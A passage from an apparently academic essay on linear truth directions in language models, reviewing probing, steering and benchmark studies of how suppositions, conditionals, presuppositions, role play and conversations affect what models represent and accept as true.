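Propositional probes would give the first two entries without the verbs. Chalmers considers them suggestive but "highly regimented", and notes that probing in general works for attitudes like belief but doesn't obviously extend to others. He also mentions that some features in a model might represent attitudes and be bound to propositions. If so, the binding subspace would have to link "Greg" and "nurse" to a third element that marks the pair as judged or supposed. This is speculative, but researchers could look for such a marker by comparing the two words' hidden states in "Because Greg is a nurse"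 and "If Greg is a nurse".

One objection is that language models have no minds and so can't believe or suppose anything. Chalmers replies that one can define *generalized* attitudes that require no mind, much as a thermostat can be said to have a target temperature. This weaker notion is enough for talking about a truth direction.

Chalmers calls what probes measure *information* and what interventions measure *use*. Use is better suited to telling a judgement from a supposition. If a model has judged that Greg is a nurse, this should still affect its answer to "What is Greg's job?" several sentences later, whereas a supposition should affect only what it infers inside the conditional. A hidden state could correlate with "Greg is a nurse" equally well in both cases and still differ in how long its effects last.

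### When the conversation changes what counts as true

People also take things as true for the length of a game or a performance. In Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, the researchers tested whether a direction for factuality survives this. They used Gemma 3 27B, a chat model from Google, and yes/no questions with each possible answer attached. Their logistic regression probe read the hidden state at "Yes" or "No". They summarized its results with the margin

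margin = Σ [φ(q, a⁺) − φ(q, a⁻)]

where φ is the probe's score, a⁺ the factual answer to question q and a⁻ the other one. The margin after a conversation divided by the margin for the same questions beforehand is the gain of that conversation.

In the first test, the user announced that it was "opposite day" and asked for the opposite of every real answer. After this first exchange, factual and non-factual answers to unrelated science questions were much less well separated. After two examples of reversed answers, non-factual answers scored higher than factual ones, so the gain was negative. The same happened in Qwen3 14B.

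This direction might have tracked the answer the model was about to give, which is normally the factual one. Lampinen and colleagues therefore trained a new probe on questions from both ordinary and opposite-day conversations, labelling the factual answers as factual in both, so that the new direction had to ignore the opposite-day reversal. They then replayed two scripted conversations, one in which an AI discusses its own consciousness and one in which an AI endorses the spiritual power of chakras and eventually calls itself a god.

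Scores for general facts stayed roughly the same, but the margin turned negative for questions about the topic of each conversation, such as "Do you experience qualia?" (qualia are conscious experiences). In the consciousness conversation, all answers also moved somewhat towards "non-factual".

The model's own answers changed in a similar way. The table gives the percentage that matched the researchers' labels:

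| Questions about | No conversation | Opposite day | Consciousness | Chakras |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0 | 11.8 | 95.0 | 95.0 |
| The model's identity | 90.0 | 26.7 | 86.7 | 63.3 |
| Consciousness | 86.4 | 45.5 | 36.4 | – |
| Chakras | 77.8 | – | – | 0 |

Some of these labels are disputable because there is no settled test for whether a model is conscious. The chakra questions are a better test, and by the end the model answered none of them correctly.

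Lampinen and colleagues varied the conversations to find out what caused the reversal:

- When Gemma wrote its own side of the consciousness conversation, the results were similar, so it didn't matter much that the original replies came from another model.
- In a scripted argument between two AIs, one claiming to be conscious and the other denying it, the margin swung back and forth depending on whose turn it was.
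- When a user told the model after the chakra conversation that it was being evaluated, and the model criticized its earlier replies, the margin partly recovered.
- The 12-billion-parameter Gemma also showed the reversal, though more weakly. The 4-billion-parameter version showed little change.

Explicit fiction changed the scores much less than the conversations did. The scores hardly moved after the model wrote a story, at the user's request, about a civilization inside the sun. They moved more after a story about a language model with the same name becoming conscious.

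### What role play implies for the acceptance reading

The results are hard to reconcile with the content reading, at least at the answer token. Neither the facts about chakras nor the model's weights changed during the conversation, so a direction that tracked truth according to the model's knowledge should have kept a positive gain.

These results fit the acceptance reading better, but only if it specifies whose acceptance counts. As with plain false statements, acceptance can't mean being put forward in the text, since both "Yes" and "No" appear as the assistant's answer. In the argument between two AIs, the scores changed with every turn, which suggests they follow the position of whichever character is speaking. It would be odd to say the model changed its mind each time. Lampinen and colleagues similarly describe the changes as role play rather than changes in belief.

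Another possible explanation is that the direction tracks which answer the character is likely to give, without anything that amounts to acceptance. Training on opposite day rules this out only for cases where an explicit instruction reverses the answers. In the chakra conversation, the model's answers and the direction went wrong together, so the experiment can't separate the two explanations. The steering results don't separate them either. Lampinen and colleagues found another direction at the token before the answer and pushed the model along it towards "Yes". This worked on chakra questions without a conversation but had the opposite effect after the chakra conversation. Its effect on the consciousness questions was more consistent.

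Suppositions could help show whether the direction tracks the speaker's position or only the expected answer. In the argument about consciousness, the sceptic might say "If I am conscious, I should be able to describe it." The sceptic neither accepts the antecedent nor is about to answer a question. If the direction tracks the speaker's position, "I am conscious" should score low in this antecedent and higher when the other AI uses the same words. If it tracks only the expected answer, there is no particular reason to expect a difference, because no answer is due at that point.

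The tests with stories have a similar gap, because a question such as "Do people live inside the sun?" is naturally about the real world, even after a story in which they do. Asking "In the story, do people live inside the sun?" would show whether the direction can also track what is true in the fiction.

### Frodo and the One Ring

*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* includes about 1,200 statements about famous fictional worlds, such as "Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor", half of them true and half false. In the study, which mainly used Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, probes trained on any one of five types of truth (definitional, empirical, logical, fictional and ethical) worked well on the other four. The serious failures of transfer involved two sets of lies.

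A direction learned from facts about the real world also separates what happens in novels from what doesn't. Frodo never existed, so correspondence to the real world can't separate true statements about him from false ones. The statements also don't include a phrase such as "In *The Lord of the Rings*". The direction must therefore follow something that real facts and established fiction have in common, such as agreement with what people usually write about the subject. The relabelling experiments treated fiction as "neither true nor false", which is compatible with this result because a group of statements can have its own place in the hidden states and still divide into true and false.

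The study also looked directly for the shared structure by extracting directions that worked on every dataset, removing them, and repeating the process for smaller groups of datasets. Definitional, empirical and fictional statements shared six further directions after the more general ones were removed. Fictional statements therefore seem to have more in common with empirical and definitional statements than with ethical ones.

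One of the two sets of lies uses pretence. The prompt was "Pretend you're a dishonest person making statements about the world", followed by a true or a false statement. The study counts the *true* statements as lies because the user has asked for falsehoods. A probe that tracked literal truth would therefore have an AUROC of 0, and one that tracked what fits the pretence would have an AUROC of 1. Probes trained on the ordinary types of truth scored about 0.55, which suggests that the pretence either nearly eliminated the difference between true and false statements along the probes' directions or reversed it for about half the statements.

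Transfer in the other direction is more informative. A probe trained on the pretence, with false statements as the positive class, had an AUROC of about 0.28 on ordinary statements. Reversing its scores would give about 0.72. So part of what separates true from false statements during the pretence also separates them outside it, and some information about literal truth remains during the pretence.

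The study also offers a better way to compare directions from different frames. Two directions can be at right angles and still rank the same sentences almost identically, if the hidden states hardly vary along the dimensions where the directions differ. Its measure takes this into account:

cos_Σ(**a**, **b**) = **a**ᵀΣ**b** / √(**a**ᵀΣ**a** × **b**ᵀΣ**b**)

Σ is the covariance matrix of the test data, which describes how much the data vary in each direction. The directions (1, 1) and (1, −1) are perpendicular, but if the first coordinate has variance 100 and the second has variance 1, the measure is 99/101, or about 0.98. Across pairs of datasets, the measure explained 98% of the variation in how well probes transferred, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine. Poulis and colleagues' nearly perpendicular directions for bare statements and judgement requests would be worth checking with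 this measure, as would any direction for antecedents.

### Why a model might learn a truth direction at all

Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, propose a *truth co-occurrence hypothesis* that could explain why predicting the next word would require a truth signal that covers claims about Paris, Frodo and arithmetic. In ordinary text, true statements tend to appear near other true ones, and false statements near other false ones. A model that detects a false claim can therefore better predict the next claim. For example, "the Earth is flat" becomes more likely after "the moon landing was a hoax".

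Their evidence from real text is weak. It comes from news articles in which annotators had labelled events as certainly true or certainly false. About 2.1% of events were certainly false, so if these were spread at random, two events in the same article would both be false 0.044% of the time. The actual rate was about twice that, 0.090%. But annotators usually apply such labels according to whether the text presents an event as having happened. An accurate report that a bomb did not explode may therefore count as containing a "false" event, so the clustering may have little to do with false assertions.

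The toy model makes the idea precise. Each training example has four tokens, x y x′ y′, where x and x′ are subjects and y and y′ their attributes, as in "Paris France Oslo Norway". With probability ρ, both attributes are correct. Otherwise, both are random. A model that has memorized the facts but ignores whether y is correct gives the right second attribute a probability of

ρ + (1 − ρ)/N

where N is the number of possible attributes. A model that does check y can be confident after a correct one and spread its bets after a wrong one. When N is large, this lowers its average prediction error by the entropy of ρ:

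H(ρ) = −ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂ (1 − ρ)

That is 1 bit if half the examples are true and only about 0.08 bits if 99% are.

Ravfogel and colleagues trained small transformers on such sequences, with ρ at 0.99 in the main experiment. Within 1,000 batches, the network had memorized the facts and predicted the correct attribute even in false sequences. A linear separation between true and false appeared only after about 7,500 batches. At roughly the same time, the network became less confident in the correct second attribute after a wrong first one.

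The mechanism can be explained in a simplified one-layer version. The network adds a vector for the subject, which includes its expected attribute, to a vector for the attribute that actually appears. If the two match, large parts cancel, so the sum is shorter than when they don't. *Layer normalization* then rescales every sum to the same length. This enlarges what is left of a short sum, which makes the next prediction more confident, and it also makes true and false sequences linearly separable. The network represents truth only as agreement with what is frequent in the training data, so the same mechanism would work for statements about Frodo as well as statements about Paris.

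Ravfogel and colleagues had Llama-3-8B complete sentences about which language a person speaks, after other sentences of the same kind. As the hypothesis predicts, the correct language was less probable after two false sentences than after two true ones, by a factor of 4.55. Steering the model with the difference of means at layer 11, multiplied by 3, tended to raise the probability of the correct language, even after false sentences. This direction seems to affect how much the output depends on the model's stored knowledge, but the result doesn't show that Llama computes the direction in the same way as the toy model.

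The model's answers about general science remained 95% correct despite the chakra conversation, so the hypothesis also has to be more limited than one signal covering a whole text. Models may track how reliable a source is on a particular topic.

### False antecedents and unreliable sources

Under this explanation, a false assertion is evidence that its source is unreliable, but a false antecedent shouldn't be, because someone can suppose a falsehood while knowing that it is false. Ravfogel and colleagues' main experiments don't test this consequence for unasserted propositions.

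Suppose 90% of sources are reliable. Reliable sources make false assertions 1% of the time and unreliable ones 50% of the time. After one false assertion, the probability that the source is reliable is

0.9 × 0.01 / (0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.5) ≈ 0.15

If both kinds of source use false antecedents equally often, the two rates cancel and the probability that the source is reliable stays at 0.9. In practice it might drop a little, because "If Paris is in Spain" suggests that the speaker isn't sure where Paris is, and "Is Paris in Spain?" suggests it even more strongly. If reliable sources used false antecedents 30% of the time and unreliable ones 50%, the probability would be 0.84, still far above 0.15.

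One could test this by repeating the Llama experiment with different frames:

- Voltaire spoke Russian. Goethe spoke …
- If Voltaire spoke Russian, someone taught him. Goethe spoke …
- Did Voltaire speak Russian? Goethe spoke …

Each would have a matching version with "French". The next sentence must be about the same topic, since reliability on one topic may not carry over to others, and must come after the conditional, where the supposition no longer applies. If the hypothesis is right, the false assertion should make "German" much less likely, while the false antecedent should make little difference. Steering towards "true" should also help less after the antecedent, because there is less distrust to undo.

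The model could have detected the falsehood even if antecedents gave a null result. It might automatically compare Voltaire with "Russian" whenever the two occur together, then not use the result because of the "if". In that case, the truth direction would keep its gain at the comma but have no effect on the next sentence. Alternatively, the "if" might prevent the comparison from affecting the direction at all.

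A first disjunct such as "Voltaire spoke Russian or …" allows only the first of these, because the model processes "Russian" before it reaches "or". If the model has started treating the text as unreliable by then, it would have to reverse this afterwards. Comparing the direction at "Russian" with the model's later predictions would show whether it does.

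## What models accept from suppositions, conditionals and questions in their answers

Researchers can also study unasserted propositions without reading activations, by asking the model about them afterwards. If a user writes "Suppose London is the capital of France." and the model then answers that London is the capital, the supposition has affected its answer, whether or not its activations moved along the truth direction. Du, Wastl and colleagues (2026) ran this test in *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It*, using a benchmark called EoBench (short for "expression of belief" benchmark).

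### How EoBench measures acceptance

Du and colleagues took 3,462 facts from PopQA, a set of questions about authors, capitals and other topics, and swapped each correct answer for a wrong one of the same kind. They wrote each false claim in 19 forms, for a total of 65,778 items. Eight of the forms matter most for assertion. The last column shows whether models accepted claims in that form significantly more or less often than claims in the other forms.

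| Form | Example | Does the speaker vouch for the claim? | Acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain statement | The capital of France is London. | yes | no clear difference |
| Supposition | Suppose London is the capital of France. | no | high |
| Counterfactual | If Berlin weren't the capital of Germany, London would be the capital of France. | no | low |
| Material conditional | If Berlin is the capital of Germany, then London is the capital of France. | yes, if Berlin is the capital of Germany | no clear difference |
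| Rhetorical question | Isn't London the capital of France? | partly | low |
| Presupposition | Did the Queen cheer because London is the capital of France? | takes it for granted | no clear difference |
| Belief report | My brother believes the capital of France is London. | no | low |
| Weak claim | The capital of France might be London. | only as a possibility | low |

The procedure has three steps:

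1. Ask "Is Paris the capital of France?" and "Is London the capital of France?" with nothing before them. Keep the item only if the model answers "Yes" and "No".
2. Put the false claim first and ask each question again, separately.
3. Count "No" to Paris and "Yes" to London as following the context (C). Count "Yes" to Paris and "No" to London as following memory (M). Drop everything else.

Two questions are necessary because models often favour the answer "No" whatever the question. The acceptance rate is C / (C + M). If a model followed the context on 45 items (C) and its memory on 30 (M), and gave mixed answers on 25, its rate would be 45/75, or 60%.

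Dropping the mixed answers can give misleading results for suppositions. A model might output "Yes" for both cities, because London is the capital in the supposed situation and Paris is the capital in reality. If it did this on 80 of 100 items, then accepted the claim on 10 of the others and rejected it on 10, its acceptance rate would be 50%, the same as if it had clearly accepted half of all the claims and rejected the rest.

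Rates also vary greatly between models. Most of the Qwen3 models followed the context very often, while Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct resisted most forms. Du and colleagues therefore ranked the 19 forms within each model, averaged each form's rank across models, and compared these averages with those from shuffled ranks. They tested 18 models with 1 to 30 billion parameters, but left out two that passed the first step on fewer than 10% of items. Shuffling the ranks for the remaining 16 models gives averages centered on 10, with a standard deviation of about 1.4.

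A form can reach significance in this test through small but consistent differences, so "high" in the table doesn't mean that models accepted most suppositions. The 16 models come from only three families, whose members probably share much of their training data, so they provide less evidence than 16 unrelated models would. Because the test compares each form with a random ranking, it doesn't show that suppositions persuade models more than plain statements do.

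### What the conditionals and questions test

EoBench's material conditionals are unusual because their antecedents are true. In one, the antecedent is that Berlin is the capital of Germany and the consequent is that London is the capital of France. On all of the main accounts of "if", a conditional with a true antecedent and a false consequent is false. A reader who knows the antecedent is true can therefore accept the conditional only by also accepting the consequent. A model that accepts the consequent may have trusted the speaker and applied modus ponens, rather than confused a conditional with an assertion.

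Counterfactuals, by contrast, suggest that the claim they contain is false. A model that accepts that London is the capital of France after reading "London would be the capital of France" has probably misread the sentence, so the low rank of this form is a good result.

The false claim is the consequent in both kinds of conditional. It comes closest to being an antecedent in "Suppose London is the capital of France."

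The rhetorical questions aren't neutral either, since "Isn't London the capital of France?" suggests that the speaker thinks it is. EoBench uses neutral questions as test questions. In every item that passes the first step, the model answered "No" to a question like "Is London the capital of France?", so asking the question was not enough to make it accept the claim.

### Model size and instruction tuning

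Larger Llama 3 and Gemma 3 models generally accepted fewer false claims than smaller ones. The instruction-tuned Gemma 3 with 1 billion parameters accepted almost all the false claims. Among instruction-tuned Qwen3 models, acceptance did not fall with size, and it stayed high at every size for most kinds of expression. Du and colleagues suggest that larger models may store facts more firmly.

In Gemma 3 and the instruction-tuned Qwen3 models, the larger models' acceptance of a claim also depended more on its form, source, certainty or tone. This could mean that larger models are more sensitive to how a speaker presents a claim. But the small Gemma accepts nearly every claim, which leaves little room for differences to appear, so it might respond to the wording in ways that its answers don't show.

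Instruction tuning usually lowered acceptance of false claims or left it about the same. The main exception was Qwen3-8B, whose tuned version accepted false claims 18.1 percentage points more often than the base version on average. Du and colleagues attribute the usual decrease to tuned models attending more to instructions and examples in the prompt. But that seems to predict an increase, because the false claim is in the prompt too. A more natural explanation is that tuning trains models to answer accurately even when users are mistaken.

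### When "yes" is the cooperative answer

Models that accept suppositions and reject belief reports may be interpreting both correctly, so a high acceptance rate for suppositions doesn't show that the models were misled. If someone says "Suppose London is the capital of France. Is Paris the capital of France?", a sensible listener may well answer "No", since the question seems to be about the supposed situation. In Stalnaker's terms, the speakers have temporarily accepted the supposition and haven't dropped it yet. Answering "No" to the same question after "My brother believes the capital of France is London" would be a mistake, because one person's belief doesn't change which situation the question is about.

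*Can LLMs Navigate Beliefs and Facts?* tests nine models on 18 ways of expressing a belief, and finds that how well they acknowledge a user's false belief depends heavily on the phrasing. It attributes the failures to models checking whether the claim is true instead of reporting what the user believes. A "No" answer can therefore mean that the claim is false, that it doesn't hold in the supposed situation, or that the user doesn't believe it.

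More specific questions would separate these meanings. "In reality, is London the capital of France?" is about the world, while "In the situation just described, is London the capital of France?" is about the supposition. A model that answers "No" to the first and "Yes" to the second has distinguished what is true from what is supposed.

### Presupposition: commitment without assertion

Someone who supposes a proposition or asks about it normally isn't committed to its truth. *Presupposition* is the exception. A person who asks "Does Anna know that Paris is in France?" takes for granted, without asserting it, that Paris is in France. The same question with "think" instead of "know" doesn't carry this commitment. Hofmann, de Marneffe and Tonhauser (2023) make the same contrast in *Projection variability of clausal complements across different operators*, with questions about whether Cole knows,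 or thinks, that Julian dances salsa.

Linguists say that a content *projects* if the speaker is committed to it even though it occurs under a word or construction that would normally remove the commitment. The usual test puts the same clause in four settings:

- Negation: Anna doesn't know that Paris is in France.
- Question: Does Anna know that Paris is in France?
- Modal: Anna may know that Paris is in France.
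- Antecedent: If Anna knows that Paris is in France, she will pass the quiz.

This is consistent with the Frege point, because all four sentences contain the same proposition and none asserts it. But it shows that a speaker can be committed to a proposition without asserting it, which allows a sharper test of the acceptance reading. Neither "If Anna knows that Paris is in France" nor "If Anna thinks that Paris is in France" asserts that Paris is in France. They differ only in the verb, which comes before the proposition and can therefore affect the hidden state at "France".

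A direction that tracks assertion should lose its gain in both sentences. One that tracks the speaker's commitment should keep it only after "knows", and one that tracks content should keep it in both. The comparison also needs the false version, "Paris is in Spain", to distinguish a change in gain from an offset. "Knows" usually introduces something true, so it might raise every score a little without changing the gain.

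### How people judge a speaker's commitment

*The CommitmentBank* (de Marneffe, Simons and Tonhauser, 2019) is the best-known dataset on commitment. It contains 1,200 passages from news articles, fiction and telephone conversations. The last sentence of each passage has a clause that follows a verb such as "know", "think" or "say", in one of the four settings above. For each passage, at least eight people rated how certain the speaker was that the clause was true, from −3 (certain it is false) through 0 (not certain either way) to +3 (certain it is true).

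Linguists traditionally divide such verbs into *factive* ones like "know", which presuppose that the clause after them is true, and nonfactive ones like "think", which don't. In these passages, the division had "very little predictive power". For example, two passages both negate "know" but imply opposite things about whether the clause is true. In one, a narrator didn't know that a serious child had a sense of humour, which implies that the child has one. In the other, a dog owner says "I don't know" that they would trade the dog in for the world, which implies that they wouldn't.

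De Marneffe and colleagues also checked how well the context alone explained the ratings. For 558 passages, they showed people everything except the last sentence and asked the same question. If people already thought the speaker was certain, the last sentence may have added little.

The corpus has 603 negations, 313 modals, 167 questions and only 117 conditionals, and 265 of the negations are of "think". An average over the whole corpus therefore mostly reflects negation. This matters because two early systems for predicting speaker commitment did well on the negations but generalized poorly to the conditionals.

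These passages are more useful than sentences about Paris for testing truth directions, because many are about fictional characters or strangers on the telephone, and the model's world knowledge usually won't settle whether the clause is true. If the score at the end of the clause rose with the human ratings, beyond what the context-only ratings explained, the direction would be responding to the speaker's commitment.

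### Does Theo have a wife?

Presuppositions in conditionals are difficult because several formal theories predict something different from what listeners infer. For "If Theo hates sonnets, so does his wife", these theories predict that the sentence presupposes only that *if* Theo hates sonnets, he has a wife, but most people conclude that he has a wife. Linguists call this mismatch the *proviso problem*.

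Azin, Dumitrescu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Know Theo Has a Wife?*, tested which of the two conclusions models draw. They paired each of 900 conditionals with an unconditional conclusion, such as "Theo has a wife", and expanded the set to about 8,500 pairs. Four small models then judged whether the conclusion followed. RoBERTa and DeBERTa, two older models trained on this kind of task, agreed with the human label on every original pair. Llama-3.2-1B agreed on 74–86%, depending on the type of sentence, and Gemma-3-1B did poorly.

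However, humans judged that the conclusion follows in all 900 original pairs, so a model that always gave this answer would also score 100%. The altered pairs are a better test because their conclusions don't follow. For example, "If Matt is a scuba diver, he'll bring his wetsuit" suggests that Matt has a wetsuit, but "If Matt is a scuba diver, John's friend will bring her wetsuit" doesn't. Before further training, the models recognized that the conclusion didn't follow in only 24–52% of altered pairs. After training on similar conditionals, all four models got fewer than 4% right when the altered sentence contained "again", as in "she'll never watch Titanic again" followed by the conclusion that she has watched *Star Wars*.

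Azin and colleagues conclude that the models match patterns instead of reasoning about meaning, which seems right for these models. The results for Llama and Gemma before training are harder to interpret, because their prompt asked whether the conclusion "must always be true", which favours the cautious answer that formal theories predict. All four models are far smaller than the leading models of 2026.

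### Saying something without asserting it

A speaker can even utter a complete declarative sentence without asserting it, for example by reading it aloud. Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Assertion and Belief*, tested whether models distinguish uttering from asserting, using a puzzle from the philosopher G. E. Moore. "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is" may well be true, since it often rains without people knowing, yet nobody can sensibly assert it. The standard explanation is that by asserting that it is raining, speakers present themselves as believing it, which they then deny in the second half of the sentence. If so, the sentence should stop sounding absurd when the speaker doesn't assert the first half.

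The study tested 12 models, including Claude Haiku 5.5 and open models from three families, on sentences such as "The side gate is closed, but I don't believe that." In one version, a teacher asks for comments and a student called Robin says the sentence. In the other, the teacher asks Robin to read "The side gate is closed." aloud from her worksheet and add a comment. The models had to say whether Robin's words made sense. The table shows how much reading aloud changed the share of "Yes" answers, in percentage points.

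| What Robin says | With reasoning | Without reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| The side gate is closed, but I don't believe that. | +53 | +40 |
| The side gate is closed, but that's okay. | +6 | +15 |
| It's my turn, but I don't believe that. | −4 | +10 |

The third sentence is as absurd as the first, but its first half isn't on the worksheet, so Robin still asserts that half. The classroom scene therefore didn't make models more lenient in general. They mostly accepted the odd sentence when the speaker had a reason to say its first half without believing it.

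This is only indirect evidence about belief, because the question was whether the words made sense. Zheng and colleagues tested belief more directly in a second experiment, which described 12 situations Robin might be in and had the models rate how likely each was, given what she had said. In three of them, Robin believes the gate is closed. In one she simply knows it, in another she pretends to doubt it to tease a worried friend, and in the third she is exhausted and says the wrong sentence.

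After a plain "The side gate is closed", at least nine of the 12 models gave those three situations 67% or more of the total, compared with the 25% they would have received if the models had rated all 12 situations equally. Those nine gave reading aloud 7–23%. So without further context, models infer that someone who says a declarative sentence believes it, but they leave some room for other explanations.

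Models may infer too strong a link between what people say and what they believe. In one situation, someone asks Robin to read out notes that say the gate is closed, but she has looked and believes it is open. At least seven models rated her as more likely to say that the gate was *not* closed than that it was. They may have predicted that she would correct the notes, or given too little weight to the fact that people can read out statements they don't believe.

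Zheng and colleagues also doubt that the models reason about the speaker at all. A listener who did would follow

P(situation | words) ∝ P(situation) × P(words | situation)

and would rule out any situation in which the speaker wouldn't say those words. The models rated the last term separately. For Moore's sentence, with reasoning switched on, each family still counted as possible 27–58% of the situations that its own ratings of the speaker had ruled out. When there was no context, 70% of the written reasoning went from a rule, such as "assertion implies belief", straight to "No". The models may therefore recognize a famous puzzle without working out what Robin believes, although written reasoning doesn't always reflect how a model reached its answer.

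Reading aloud would also be well suited to testing a truth direction. "Paris is in Spain." has the same words, word order and full stop whether Robin tells the class or reads it from her worksheet, so neither an "if" nor a question mark can explain a difference between the two cases. The context showing that Robin is only reading comes before the sentence, so it can affect every hidden state in it.

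### What answers can't show about encoding

A model's answer shows that the claim in the prompt affected the answer, but not how. After "Suppose London is the capital of France.", a model could answer "Yes" to the question about London on either the acceptance or the content reading, because it could use the supposition with or without the truth direction, as with antecedents. It might also just repeat the city mentioned in the prompt, without treating the claim as supposed or true.

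A "Yes" is also consistent with the whole-sentence reading, because "Suppose…" is a request and has no truth value for the direction to track. A "No" is no clearer, because the model might not have accepted the supposition, or might have accepted it but taken the question to be about the real world.

Models can also reach similar answers through different processes. In Azin and colleagues' study, RoBERTa and DeBERTa both reached about 99% accuracy on conditionals with a more complicated structure. But phrases such as "his wife" contributed far more than the average word to RoBERTa's answers and less than average to DeBERTa's, according to a method that estimates each word's contribution.

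Activations alone don't show what a model accepts in its answers either. Schouten and colleagues found that instruction tuning made truth scores more sensitive to whether a text called a premise correct, while in EoBench it usually made answers less dependent on the context. The two experiments used different models and materials, so their results don't contradict each other, but they show why it is unsafe to infer one measurement from the other. Even when activations and answers change together, as in Lampinen and colleagues' conversation about chakras, it is unclear whether the answer depends on the direction measured in the activations.

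### Measuring answers and the truth direction together

All of EoBench's models have open weights, so researchers could record activations while running it. The benchmark would need three changes.

The most important change to EoBench is to add true claims. The gain is a difference between true and false items, so nobody can calculate it from the existing data, which contain only false claims. Each false item, such as "Suppose London is the capital of France.", needs a matching true one, such as "Suppose Paris is the capital of France."

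It also needs the missing frames, including antecedents ("If London is the capital of France, …"), the same clauses after "because", and sentences that someone reads aloud. Finally, the claim should have the same wording in every frame and end in the same word whether it is true or false, such as "London is the capital of France" rather than "The capital of France is London".

The experiment would then run as follows:

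1. Find a truth direction from plain affirmative and negated statements on other topics, such as authors, using the difference of means at several layers.
2. Record the score at the first punctuation mark after each claim, before any question.
3. In separate runs, ask whether London is the capital of France "in reality" and "in the situation just described", along with EoBench's original questions.
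4. Compare each frame's gain and offset with its answers, and keep mixed answers as a category of their own.

The question comes after the claim, so it can't change the score from step 2. If the answers differ, the difference must come from how the model later uses the claim.

The table shows how one could interpret the results for suppositions. The answers are about London, and the scores are for true and false claims, on the scale where plain true and false statements score +2 and −2 respectively.

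| Scores (true / false) | "In the situation just described" | "In reality" | Likely interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| +2 / −2 | yes | no | The direction tracks content, and the model uses the supposition in another way. |
| +2 / +2 | yes | no | The direction tracks acceptance, including temporary acceptance. |
| 0 / 0 | yes | no | The direction responds only to asserted claims or to complete sentences with a truth value. |
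| +2 / +2 | yes | yes | The model has adopted the claim instead of just supposing it. |
| +2 / −2 | yes | yes | The answers don't follow the direction, perhaps because the model repeats the city. |

EoBench's own questions can't distinguish the second row from the fourth, because they don't specify which situation they are about.

Comparing individual facts would add detail, but scores and answers could be correlated across facts even if the model never used the direction to answer. If a model has only weakly learned a country's capital, true and false claims about it may score almost the same, and a prompt may also easily change the model's answer. It is safer to compare frames for the same fact, for example by testing whether the false claims whose scores rise most after "Suppose" are also the ones the model becomes most likely to accept.

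The last step is to change the score and see whether the answer changes. *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads* (2026) reports that steering along probe directions reliably changes what models do, with particularly encouraging results for single attention heads, the components within a layer that carry information from one token to another. Researchers could apply the same shift towards "false" as for antecedents, then ask both questions. Repeating the test with random directions of the same length would show whether the effect comes only from damaging the hidden state.

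If the shift affected only answers about reality, the model would have to keep track of what the user is supposing somewhere else.
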